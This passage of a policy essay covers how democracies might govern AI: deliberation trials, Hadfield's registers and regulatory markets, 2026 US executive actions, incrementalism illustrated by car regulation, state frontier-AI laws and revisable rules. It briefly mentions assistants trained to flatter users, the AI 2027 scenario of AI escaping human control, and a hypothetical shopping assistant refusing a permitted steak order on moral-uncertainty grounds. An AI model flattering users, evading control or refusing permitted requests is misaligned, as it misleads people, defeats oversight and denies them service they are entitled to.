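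In a smaller trial of 60 debates, Flechtner then gave the agents characters based on real participants' answers. The agents began further apart than the humans had, but the index did not improve. Citizens' policy choices had mostly converged as they came to see the arguments in similar ways. The agents came to agree more about the arguments but kept their policy choices, rather like people looking for reasons to support what they already think.

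Twelve topics is a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, these results are a good reason not to let simulated citizens decide anything on real citizens' behalf. They are a much weaker reason to avoid using a model to take notes or draft a compromise that people can reject, and Flechtner accepts such uses.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that training on people's ratings teaches assistants to agree with whoever is using them. Two neighbours with opposite views on machine sentencing could separately ask the same chatbot about it and both come away reassured. Neither would learn why the other objects, so both would be less prepared for a public meeting on the subject.

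### Registers and licensed regulators

After a vote, someone still has to find out what companies are building and write the technical details. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that debates about AI concentrate on which rules to adopt and neglect the institutions that produce rules. It proposes laws that create those institutions and leave much of the content of the rules until later.

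One would require developers to register their most advanced models with a national office before selling them, an idea she first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. The developer would disclose how much computation and data it used, where the data came from, how it tested the model, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The office would keep this confidential and would not require the model to pass a test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work, and would face penalties if they didn't.

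People with opposed hopes for AI could support registering models, because all of them may want the government to know which models exist. However, Hadfield also wants the office to be able to suspend a model's registration when it discovers a serious danger, which would force customers to stop using the model. An official would then have to decide which dangers are serious enough, and supporters may disagree.

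Hadfield would also register AI agents. If an agent orders 5,000 chairs and nobody pays, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. Company registers already solve this problem for businesses by recording a name and an address for legal papers. Legislators could decide separately whether the agent's user or its developer should pay.

Her most ambitious proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government sets a result that companies must achieve, such as self-driving cars that crash less often than human drivers, and licenses several private regulators to compete for customers. Each regulator sets its own tests and requirements for achieving the result, and every developer must sign up with one and satisfy it. The government checks whether each regulator's methods achieve the result, and suspends or cancels its licence if they don't.

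Hadfield intends this design to solve two problems. The first is that governments don't know enough to write detailed rules for AI, whereas private regulators could attract the money and staff to invent better tests. The second is that companies and industry standards bodies have been deciding how much risk is acceptable, which she calls a democratic deficit. In a regulatory market, the government would make that decision.

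The danger is that developers will pick the most lenient private regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield replies that a private regulator loses all its business if it loses its licence. She claims only that private regulators would probably be no easier for companies to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder.

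Her reply is persuasive when officials can count the results. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a fleet of self-driving cars that covered a billion miles would match human drivers if it caused about 12 deaths, and officials would notice if it caused 30. They cannot judge a private regulator's work on bioweapons by counting attacks, because they hope there will be none. They would have to judge its tests instead, and they would have hired it because they lacked the expertise to do that.

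Disagreements also return when the government chooses the result. Hadfield notes that statisticians have many mutually incompatible measures of bias in software. A government that regulates hiring software has to pick one, and with it a view of what is fair to applicants. But officials would have to make this choice openly, and voters could hold them responsible for it.

### Many centres of decision

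Hadfield still relies on a government to set the results. In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues would divide authority much more widely. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they do not speak for the company. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics, so they share little of Habermas's hope for discussion. They ask how people can live together while they still disagree, rather than how to align AI with human values.

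Under Leibo and colleagues' appropriateness framework, developers would aim for AI that behaves suitably in each setting. A tech-support assistant should never make a crude joke, but a comedy writer's assistant sometimes should, even if both run on the same model. To achieve this, the researchers want AI systems to have more information about their setting, communities to adapt the systems to their own norms, and the systems to keep learning from approval and disapproval. They also want polycentric governance, in which users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide only some matters.

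A Catholic school and a secular one, for example, could use the same model as a tutor but have it discuss abortion differently. The state education department could require both tutors to teach the biology accurately, and the model's developer could stop either tutor from explaining how to make a weapon. The communities Brian Boyd discusses, such as the Amish, need a shared idea of the good life, but a pupil at either school is subject to several authorities at once and can appeal to one against another.

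Someone has to settle conflicts between these authorities. If the department and the Catholic school disagree about what counts as biology, a court will probably decide, so the framework depends on an older procedure that both sides accept. The developer's limits also apply to every school that uses its model. When a few companies make nearly all the leading models, they set some of the rules for everyone. Leibo and colleagues worry about this, and regard any one group having overwhelming power as the main danger.

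They also acknowledge that people obey rules for many reasons, including force, self-interest and habit, so a society with few protesters may still contain many people who have not accepted its rules. Their approach works better for AI tutors than for AI that could help cause a pandemic. If one community allows a model that can help design a virus, its neighbours are in danger too, whatever they have decided.

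### Washington in 2026

In 2026 American officials made several decisions about advanced AI with much less procedure than any of these proposals would require. They worried that new models could help people break into computer systems, and in May they drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to examine the most capable models before release. According to PPC Land (2026), Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The version he signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

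In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to share their models. The agencies also had to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Trump ruled out a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress.

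Ten days later, long before the agencies' deadline, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

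The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary arrangement in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". The left-leaning think tank opposes Trump on most things, but it may be right here, since a company that had watched Anthropic withdraw its models would probably not feel free to refuse.

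The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires American agencies to publish a draft of a rule, invite comments from anyone, and explain their final choice. People can sue if the choice is arbitrary. Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a state that makes cinemas submit films to a censor in advance must carry the burden of proving that a film is unlawful, decide quickly, and get a prompt ruling from a court. Lawyers dispute how far such protections cover AI models, but the court's conditions are a useful list of what a fair approval process contains.

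Anthropic had little procedural protection in June. No agency had published a standard for when a model was too dangerous to release, and the one the agencies were writing would be secret. Hospitals and software firms that had started using the models had no formal chance to comment. Trump's order also included a clause denying anyone rights to enforce in court, though nearly all executive orders include one.

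Officials could reasonably answer that a model able to find holes in banking software might do great damage during a two-month comment period, and that publishing the test would help developers train models to pass it. These are good reasons to act first and keep some evidence secret, but not to skip a later hearing. Congress could allow emergency orders that expire after two weeks unless officials persuade a judge to extend them, and the judge could read the secret evidence.

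The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, relies on the companies themselves. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

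The Accord's auditors resemble Hadfield's private regulators, but her regulators need a government licence and can lose it. Under the Accord, a company hires its own auditor, and no public body has the legal power to disqualify that auditor. Nobody voted on the Accord, so people who wanted stricter rules have little reason to feel bound by it. The companies could also abandon it when it becomes expensive.

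### Do procedures need agreement too?

A fair procedure is not neutral between values. A vote in which everyone counts equally assumes that everyone should, and someone who thinks that religious scholars or engineers ought to decide can reject it. Steingrüber and Baum set out this problem in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025). An unjustified procedure can't justify its result, and a vote on the procedure would need a procedure of its own. Waldron's followers face the same problem when they argue with supporters of strong courts, since a majority vote to take power from judges will not persuade anyone who thinks majorities need judges to restrain them.

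Organisers can also settle much before anyone takes part. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project that asked community groups what makes a public space inclusive, in order to train an image generator. Participants came up with 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images on those criteria 37,710 times. Many of the comparisons were neutral, which might have meant that a square felt safe to one person and threatening to another, or that a picture couldn't show the difference. The training method needed a winner from each pair, so it could not use that information. Mushkani wants participants to be able to challenge the categories as well as vote within them.

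Organised interests often dominate open procedures. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8.5 million of them, and one college student on the other side had sent 7.7 million. Language models now make such comments easier to write and harder to detect. Random selection, as in Ireland, protects against this better than an open invitation because a company can't choose who sits in the assembly, though it can still lobby the officials who choose the question and the witnesses.

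Leaving the decisions to experts would avoid crowds and fake comments, but it raises a similar question about whose values count. One method that Steingrüber and Baum discuss multiplies how good or bad an action would be on each moral view by the probability that the view is right, and adds the results. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that buying meat is harmless, which they score as 1, and a 20% chance that it is seriously wrong, which they score as −10. The total is 0.8 minus 2, or −1.2, so a shopping assistant that followed this method would refuse to order a steak, although the experts thought buying it was probably harmless. The refusal depends on the score of −10, and the customer might well question who chose it.

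Steingrüber and Baum call this kind of uncertainty a justificatory gap. Nobody can justify imposing values on others by proving them correct, so supporters of democratic approaches try to fill the gap with political approval. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this always works. They worry that people who disagree deeply will approve only a minimum, too little to regulate AI effectively, and that adding more would again impose values on some people. The statements kept in the public's constitution for Anthropic support that worry.

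Steingrüber and Baum leave open how to justify the procedure itself. But in answer to a different objection, they suggest that people who are unsure about values in general may still be fairly certain that forcing someone to do something requires a good reason. Supporters of voting could use that point, since most people are surer of it than of the purpose of work. The argument won't satisfy a committed opponent of equality, but a procedure that assumes equal respect will have fewer opponents than a law that assumes one view of a good life.

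Steingrüber and Baum also argue that procedure matters most when people cannot avoid an AI system. If one shopping assistant refuses to order meat and the customer can easily use another, they think she has not been forced to do anything, just as a vegan supermarket forces nobody. If every shop accepts orders only through that assistant, she has lost a choice, and someone owes her a justification. They therefore recommend combining expert judgement with public participation and preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable. A government could let schools pick their own AI tutors without much formal process, and save hearings, votes and appeals for decisions that people cannot escape, such as who passes sentence in court.

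Those are also the hardest decisions to reverse. In Habermas's account, a minority accepts defeat partly because it expects another chance. The legislator who lost the vote on machine sentencing may expect one too in the first few years. But if the courts stop training new judges, he could win the argument twenty years later and find nobody left who knows how to do the job.

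## Small steps

Incrementalism means making policy by small changes to existing rules, and comparing those changes with each other instead of with an ideal. A government that changes only a little at a time is less likely to find, twenty years later, that nobody can reverse its mistake. The best-known case for incrementalism is *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), by the Yale economist Charles Lindblom.

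### Root and branch

Lindblom imagines an official writing a policy on inflation. The official could list every value that inflation affects, such as full employment, business profits and the safety of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth giving up for another. He would then list every possible policy, from strict central price controls to none, and pick the one that achieved the most. Lindblom called this the root method because the official starts from fundamentals every time. A government that used it for AI would decide what AI is for before writing any rules.

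He thought the root method demanded more knowledge than anyone has. In the branch method, which he believed most officials already use, an official compares the current policy with a few slightly different alternatives. Suppose a regulator makes doctors recheck all 100,000 scans that software marks as normal each year, at $20 a scan, and someone proposes rechecking only half. The change would save $1 million and, on past evidence, delay the discovery of five cancers. The regulator has to decide whether finding those five cancers early is worth $200,000 each, rather than how safety ranks against thrift in general. Colleagues who would argue for months about the general question may agree on the specific one.

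Under the root method, a good policy is one that achieves the stated objective, while under the branch method it is one that the people involved agree on, whatever their objectives. Lindblom repeats a suggestion that Congress kept extending old-age insurance because liberals wanted a stronger federal welfare programme and conservatives wanted to reduce unions' demands for private pensions. Sunstein later described similar agreements, but Lindblom was more interested in what happens after people agree. A small step resembles earlier steps, so officials can predict its effects better than those of a large one. They also find out whether they were right before going further, and can often fix an error quickly.

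An official who uses the branch method deliberately ignores many consequences. Lindblom argued that other people would notice them, because in a country where citizens are free to organise, "almost every interest has its watchdog". Farmers, for example, will notice if a highway department forgets about farmland. No part of the US government planned the distribution of income, yet a policy emerged as unions, farm groups, school boards, tax authorities and housing agencies reacted to each other. Small steps make this easier, because each group can guess what the others will do next and repair the damage. Lindblom conceded that some watchdogs were weak and that one agency might destroy something of value before another could act, but he thought central planners would accidentally lose things too.

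### The motor car

Americans regulated the car in roughly this way. No legislature decided whether cars were for farmers, commuters, holidaymakers or delivery firms. In 1901 Connecticut set statewide speed limits of 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 in the country, and New York began registering vehicles. Massachusetts and Missouri required drivers to have licences from 1903, and South Dakota became the last state to do so in 1954. Rhode Island started testing drivers in 1908. Cities worked out the rules of the road as they went. New York City adopted a traffic code in 1903, Cleveland installed an electric signal in 1914, and from 1926 states could copy a model vehicle code.

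For sixty years legislators mostly blamed accidents on drivers. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that manufacturers could make crashes much less deadly and chose not to. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. In June 1966 the Senate voted 76 to 0 for the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. Officials then wrote standards part by part, covering steering columns, windscreens, door locks and, from 1968, seat belts.

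Most people did not wear their seat belts. Under a federal standard, many 1974 cars had a device that kept the engine from starting until everyone in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, partly because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could set it off, and Congress ended the requirement in October 1974. In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts. National use rose from about 14% in 1983 to about 92% in 2023, though New Hampshire still leaves the choice to adults. Lindblom hoped the branch method would work this way, with policymakers quickly reversing a mistake and then trying a different small step.

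Congress was less cautious about car exhaust. California had required simple controls on new cars in the early 1960s, and the first federal exhaust limits applied to 1968 models. In 1970 Congress demanded that new cars emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons within five years, which no manufacturer knew how to do at an acceptable price. The companies won more than one extension, but they fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 models and met both targets by the early 1980s. Demanding a large cut and then making small corrections to the deadline probably achieved more than small steps alone would have.

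The federal figures on road deaths depend a good deal on how one counts.

| | Deaths | Per 100 million miles driven | Per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,300 | 24.1 | 12.2 |
| 1966 | 50,900 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| 2000 | 41,900 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| 2014 | 32,700 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
| 2021 | 43,200 | 1.4 | 13.0 |

Traffic deaths per mile fell by 94% in a century. More than three-quarters of that fall came before the 1966 Act, so much of it was due to better roads, practised drivers and traffic rules. The Act still mattered. Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that safety equipment in vehicles had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, over half of them through seat belts. He worked for the agency that wrote the rules, but the effect of a seat belt in a crash is easy to check.

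Deaths per resident, however, were slightly higher in 2021 than in 1921. Each mile had become far safer, but Americans were driving many more of them. Measuring safety per mile takes the amount of driving as given.

### What the small steps left alone

In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes American streets around 1920 as places where people walked, traded and let their children play. Many residents thought that a driver who hit a child had no right to drive so fast. In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a device on every car that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. Los Angeles restricted where pedestrians could cross in 1925, and other cities copied its ordinance. Each rule looked like a modest safety measure, but together they gave the street to cars without anyone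 voting on that change.

Zoning worked similarly. City after city required builders to provide parking, which spread buildings further apart and made walking less practical. Congress took a large step in 1956, when it agreed to pay 90% of the cost of a 41,000-mile motorway network. Building it displaced more than a million people. By 2019 about 85% of American workers commuted by car and 5% by public transport.

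A Houston resident who would prefer a tram can't get one by small steps now. A tram line needs passengers living close to it, and people settled where the roads led, so the city would have to change its roads, parking requirements and transport more or less together. Pal, in *Assessing incrementalism*, says one of Lindblom's basic assumptions was that governments can reverse small decisions. Pal thinks this has been challenged by later work on path dependence, in which early choices make it steadily harder to choose differently later. University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a page of teaching notes, recommends steps that enlarge future options, whereas American cities that tore up their tram tracks reduced theirs.

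The watchdogs were also unequal, with well-funded organisations for drivers and manufacturers but very little for pedestrians. Federal crash standards have mainly protected people inside the vehicle, and pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022.

### Science or inertia?

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror asked in 1964 whether muddling through was a science or just inertia. He thought small steps made sense under three conditions: existing policies already produce mostly satisfactory results, the problem stays much the same over time, and so do the means of dealing with it. The car met these conditions for long stretches, since a 1967 model crashed in much the same way as a 1966 one. The first condition is the most awkward, because someone has to decide whose satisfaction counts when most car owners are satisfied but families who lost their homes to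 a motorway are not.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought this was the usual outcome. *Policy Adoption*, a textbook chapter, reports his criticism that incremental decisions reflect the interests of the most powerful and best organised and neglect the poor and unorganised. He also noted that some decisions, such as declaring war, can't be made in small steps, and that they set the context for many small ones. The 1956 motorway programme fits his description well.

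Etzioni's alternative was mixed scanning. *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) defines it as combining fundamental decisions with incremental ones that prepare for them or work out their details. He compared it to weather satellites with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that zooms in on anything odd the first has shown. An incrementalist would only photograph places where storms had formed recently. Mixed scanning might have warned cities about their motorways. But somebody still has to make the fundamental decision once the broad scan finds a problem, and people who disagree about what a city is for will disagree about that decision too.

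Lindblom's 1979 reply, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, argued that small steps need not be slow, and that a rapid series of them can change a society more than an occasional grand reform. The US pension programme supports his argument, since *Policy Adoption* says many small decisions have made it vastly different from the one Congress authorised in 1935. Hans Blokland's *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* also defends him, saying that critics have confused a preference for marginal changes with conservatism. If American policy moved too slowly, Lindblom blamed the many people who can veto a change.

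But he later retracted much of what he had said about the watchdogs. By 1979 he thought that rival groups often adjusted to each other weakly or not at all on what he called grand issues, such as the distribution of wealth and corporate privileges, because business had far more influence than anyone else and also shaped what citizens thought worth discussing. *Assessing incrementalism* adds that his original theory assumed that American parties agreed on fundamentals, and that the "culture wars" have made this assumption untenable. Small steps can still work between people who disagree deeply, as they did with old-age insurance, but they work less well when one side can keep the subject off the agenda.

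### Three state laws in ten months

American states have been regulating the most advanced AI in small steps of the kind Lindblom described. California went first, in September 2025, with SB 53. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers.

New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. They dropped the ban on release, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. New York also made two modest additions, giving developers 72 hours to report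 an incident instead of California's 15 days and creating a state office to oversee them. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the office had opened registration for large developers, ahead of the law taking effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state. California had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53.

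Legislators compared each bill mostly with the last state's law. That helped supporters, because a company that already publishes a framework for California can hardly argue in Illinois that frameworks are impossible. Companies prefer similar rules everywhere, which keeps each state's law close to the others and pulled New York's back towards California's. People with very different hopes for AI could vote for each step. No state's legislators had to predict how independent audits would work across the whole country, because Illinois will test them.

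The sequence also has the faults that Etzioni described. Developers had lobbyists in all three capitals, but job applicants rejected by software had hardly anyone lobbying for them, and none of the three laws is about them. The steps may not continue, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws. The legislators also all focused on catastrophes that a few large companies might cause, so improving these laws will do little to decide what AI is used for day to day.

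### AI as a normal technology

The best argument for this unhurried approach is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which gradually changed nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adopting them. Adoption depends on how fast organisations and people change their habits, and on safety rules in fields such as medicine. American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the whole building around small motors.

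In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to learn from failures. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb accidents and recover, and to gather better evidence about how people use AI. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

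Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the thesis more than they have changed it. In September 2025 they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and then escapes human control within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people do, and that if companies soon built and deployed such a system, it would not be normal. Both also supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the measures that the three states have been adding. Legislators can therefore vote for them without first deciding who is right about the next ten years.

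Evidence from late 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI adoption is gradual. Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December show a quarter of American businesses using AI. Gallup found in the third quarter that 16% of employees used it at work every day. A hospital regulator who sees similar adoption rates can probably still proceed by small steps, at least if she watches which skills are disappearing.

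AI companies, however, adopt their own products almost at once, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild the factory before electricity helped. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

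### When the technology moves further than the rules

Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and audits start about eighteen months later, so auditors will be examining systems that legislators had not seen when they passed it. Suppose the length of task that AI can finish doubles every four months, roughly the pace METR measured in 2024 and 2025. After eighteen months, AI could finish tasks 23 times as long. At twice that pace, the tasks would be about 500 times as long. The second figure is not a forecast, and a model that can finish longer tasks is not proportionally more dangerous.

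Dror's conditions do not hold for AI, because both the problem and the means of dealing with it change between steps. A test that catches one model misbehaving may miss misbehavior in the next. Lindblom's official can apply the lessons of one step to the next only if the two are similar.

Some steps stay useful longer than others. A duty to report a break-in within 72 hours means the same thing however capable the intruding agent was, but a threshold such as 10^26 training operations becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less computation.

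State legislatures can follow Lindblom's advice to take the steps faster only to a limited extent, because most meet for just a few months a year. Etzioni's wide-angle camera might help, and METR's assessment is fairly close to one, since METR's staff saw internal data that outsiders normally don't. But Anthropic allowed the assessment voluntarily, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could speed up rival developers.

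Legislators could also take one large step early and adjust it afterwards, as Congress did with car exhaust in 1970. Congress could risk setting the wrong deadline, because late catalytic converters meant a few more years of smog. Legislators who expect AI to escape human control would not accept a similar delay, and those who think the danger is imaginary would oppose the large step.

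## Rules built to be revised

Legislators who expect a rule to go out of date can write into the law when and how officials will revise it in light of evidence. This is called adaptive regulation. Incrementalists also expect to change course, but they don't have to do so at a set time or for a set reason. A legislator who thinks AI may soon escape human control and one who thinks the danger is imaginary might still agree on a rule that becomes stricter or looser depending on who turns out to be right.

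### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem that revisable rules address. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One of his examples was the car. In 1908, people could still have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol (Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

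Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. He called a decision corrigible if people could discover a mistake and repair the damage, both quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for in a technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. By this standard, a school's decision to rent a chatbot by the month is corrigible, but a government's decision to sign a 20-year contract for a data centre is not. Collingridge accepted that flexibility costs money, because small and varied units lose economies of scale.

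Croy objects that nobody can choose the most corrigible option without some ability to predict. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it, and a developer needs at least a rough forecast to decide how much flexibility to build in. Croy gives the more modest advice that, while knowledge is scarce, people should pursue several designs and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

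The dilemma is also milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on the UCLA Law Review's website, argues that a new machine often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators who know what soot does to lungs therefore need not wait to see the effects of soot from a new engine. Control is much harder when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when one name covers many different things, as "artificial intelligence" does. Hiring software that rejects women does a familiar harm, but officials know much less about what happens to an office when its staff stop writing their own letters.

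### Four ways to plan a revision

Legislators can set a review date, by which officials must reconsider a rule, or add an expiry clause, which ends the rule on a given day unless somebody renews it. They can allow a new product only in a supervised trial. They can also name a trigger, an event that brings a rule into force. A city deciding how its police may use face recognition could choose any of these.

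| | What the city writes in advance | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | The council will reconsider the rules in 2029 | The rules continue |
| Expiry clause | Police may use the software until 2029 | Police have to stop |
| Supervised trial | Twenty officers may use the software for a year | Those officers have to stop |
| Trigger | After three wrongful arrests, a judge must approve every search | Nothing changes, even after a fourth wrongful arrest |

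Anyone who is happy with the result in the last column can get it by delaying. A police chief who likes the software would therefore prefer a review date, and a civil libertarian would prefer an expiry clause.

The EU's AI Act calls a supervised trial a regulatory sandbox. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the company and the authority to agree on a plan that sets out the trial's objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. Each member state should have at least one sandbox running by August 2027.

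Legislators can also postpone a date once it arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) favours waiting for evidence and praises a 2004 American law on private space travel. The law kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing rules to protect the people on board unless a serious incident occurred. Passengers had to give informed consent, and the agency still licensed launches and investigated accidents. ICLE argues that waiting has an option value because officials can later base rules on flight data instead of guesses.

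ICLE gives the end date as 2023, but Congress originally set it at 2012. In 2014 a Virgin Galactic craft broke up during a test flight, killing one of its pilots, and the next year Congress extended the ban on rules by eight years. It has since moved the date to 2028. Companies had flown few passengers, so officials did lack data. But if legislators extend a deadline whenever data are scarce, companies have little reason to produce any.

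### Five programmes out of 32

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that planned to revise their own rules. They counted a programme only if officials had committed in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and had made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. They found 32 candidates by searching past reform orders and asking lawyers and officials. Only five met the definition: standards for common air pollutants, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and separate nutrition guidelines for people and animals.

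McCray and colleagues ruled out more than half of the candidates because they could not confirm that officials had carried out the reviews, or because the reviews covered only minor requirements. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton told agencies to re-examine their old rules, but only Bush's initiative left a public record of what the agencies did. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects, while others did studies but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but the staff McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no one using them to adjust the rules.

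The air pollution programme worked best. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each standard every five years. The agency's scientists summarise the research, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. The EPA missed many of its deadlines and began some reviews only after opponents sued. Still, regulators who had started by limiting visible black smoke learned that smaller particles did more harm and changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres across and later those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles produces roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of federal regulation.

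In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work apart from the people who change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but does not certify aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent after cargo doors failed on DC-10s in 1974 and critics accused the FAA, among others, of resisting its advice. The AEC, which promoted the reactors it regulated, never had such a separation. A government can also undermine this separation. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the outside specialists who checked the EPA's summaries of air pollution research.

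Planned revision has few advocates. Officials worry that companies will not take a rule seriously if it may soon change, and they would rather spend their small budgets on new rules. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to an unstable one, and that public-interest groups fear having to fight richer opponents again every few years. Their survey was informal and may have missed some programmes. Its most useful finding is that once everyone treats a rule as permanent, scientists have little reason to study its effects and nobody wants to pay them to.

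### What a trial is worth

Suppose a government is considering software that would decide traffic cases without a judge. Officials think there is a 70% chance that it will work well, which they value at 10, and a 30% chance that it will wrongly punish many drivers, which they value at −30. Permanent approval has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = −2. A ban is worth 0, so a government that had to choose permanently would ban the software.

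Now suppose a few courts try the software for a year while judges elsewhere carry on as before, and this shows whether it works. If it does, the government adopts it everywhere and gains the 10. If it doesn't, the government ends the trial, refunds the fines and loses only 5. The trial's expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5.

The gain from a trial disappears if the government cannot undo the harm. For example, the government might dismiss its judges and sell the courthouses during the trial year, or drivers who wrongly lost their licences might lose their jobs and then their homes. If bad software still causes a loss of 30, the trial is worth −2, the same as permanent approval.

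Officials can use this reasoning without knowing the exact probability of harm, which partly answers Croy. With these values, permanent approval beats a ban only if the chance of harm is below 25%, while the trial beats a ban if the chance is below about 67%. Even if the government fails to stop harmful software one time in three, because the evidence is misleading or the supplier has powerful friends, the trial is still worth 3.

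But the calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success. The legislator who thinks only a citizen may punish another would count accurate machine sentencing as a loss, perhaps −10. For him the trial is worth 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−5) = −8.5. Better software would not change his mind, and he would have good reason to oppose the trial, since a successful one would lead to the machine sentencing he objects to.

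### Recombinant DNA

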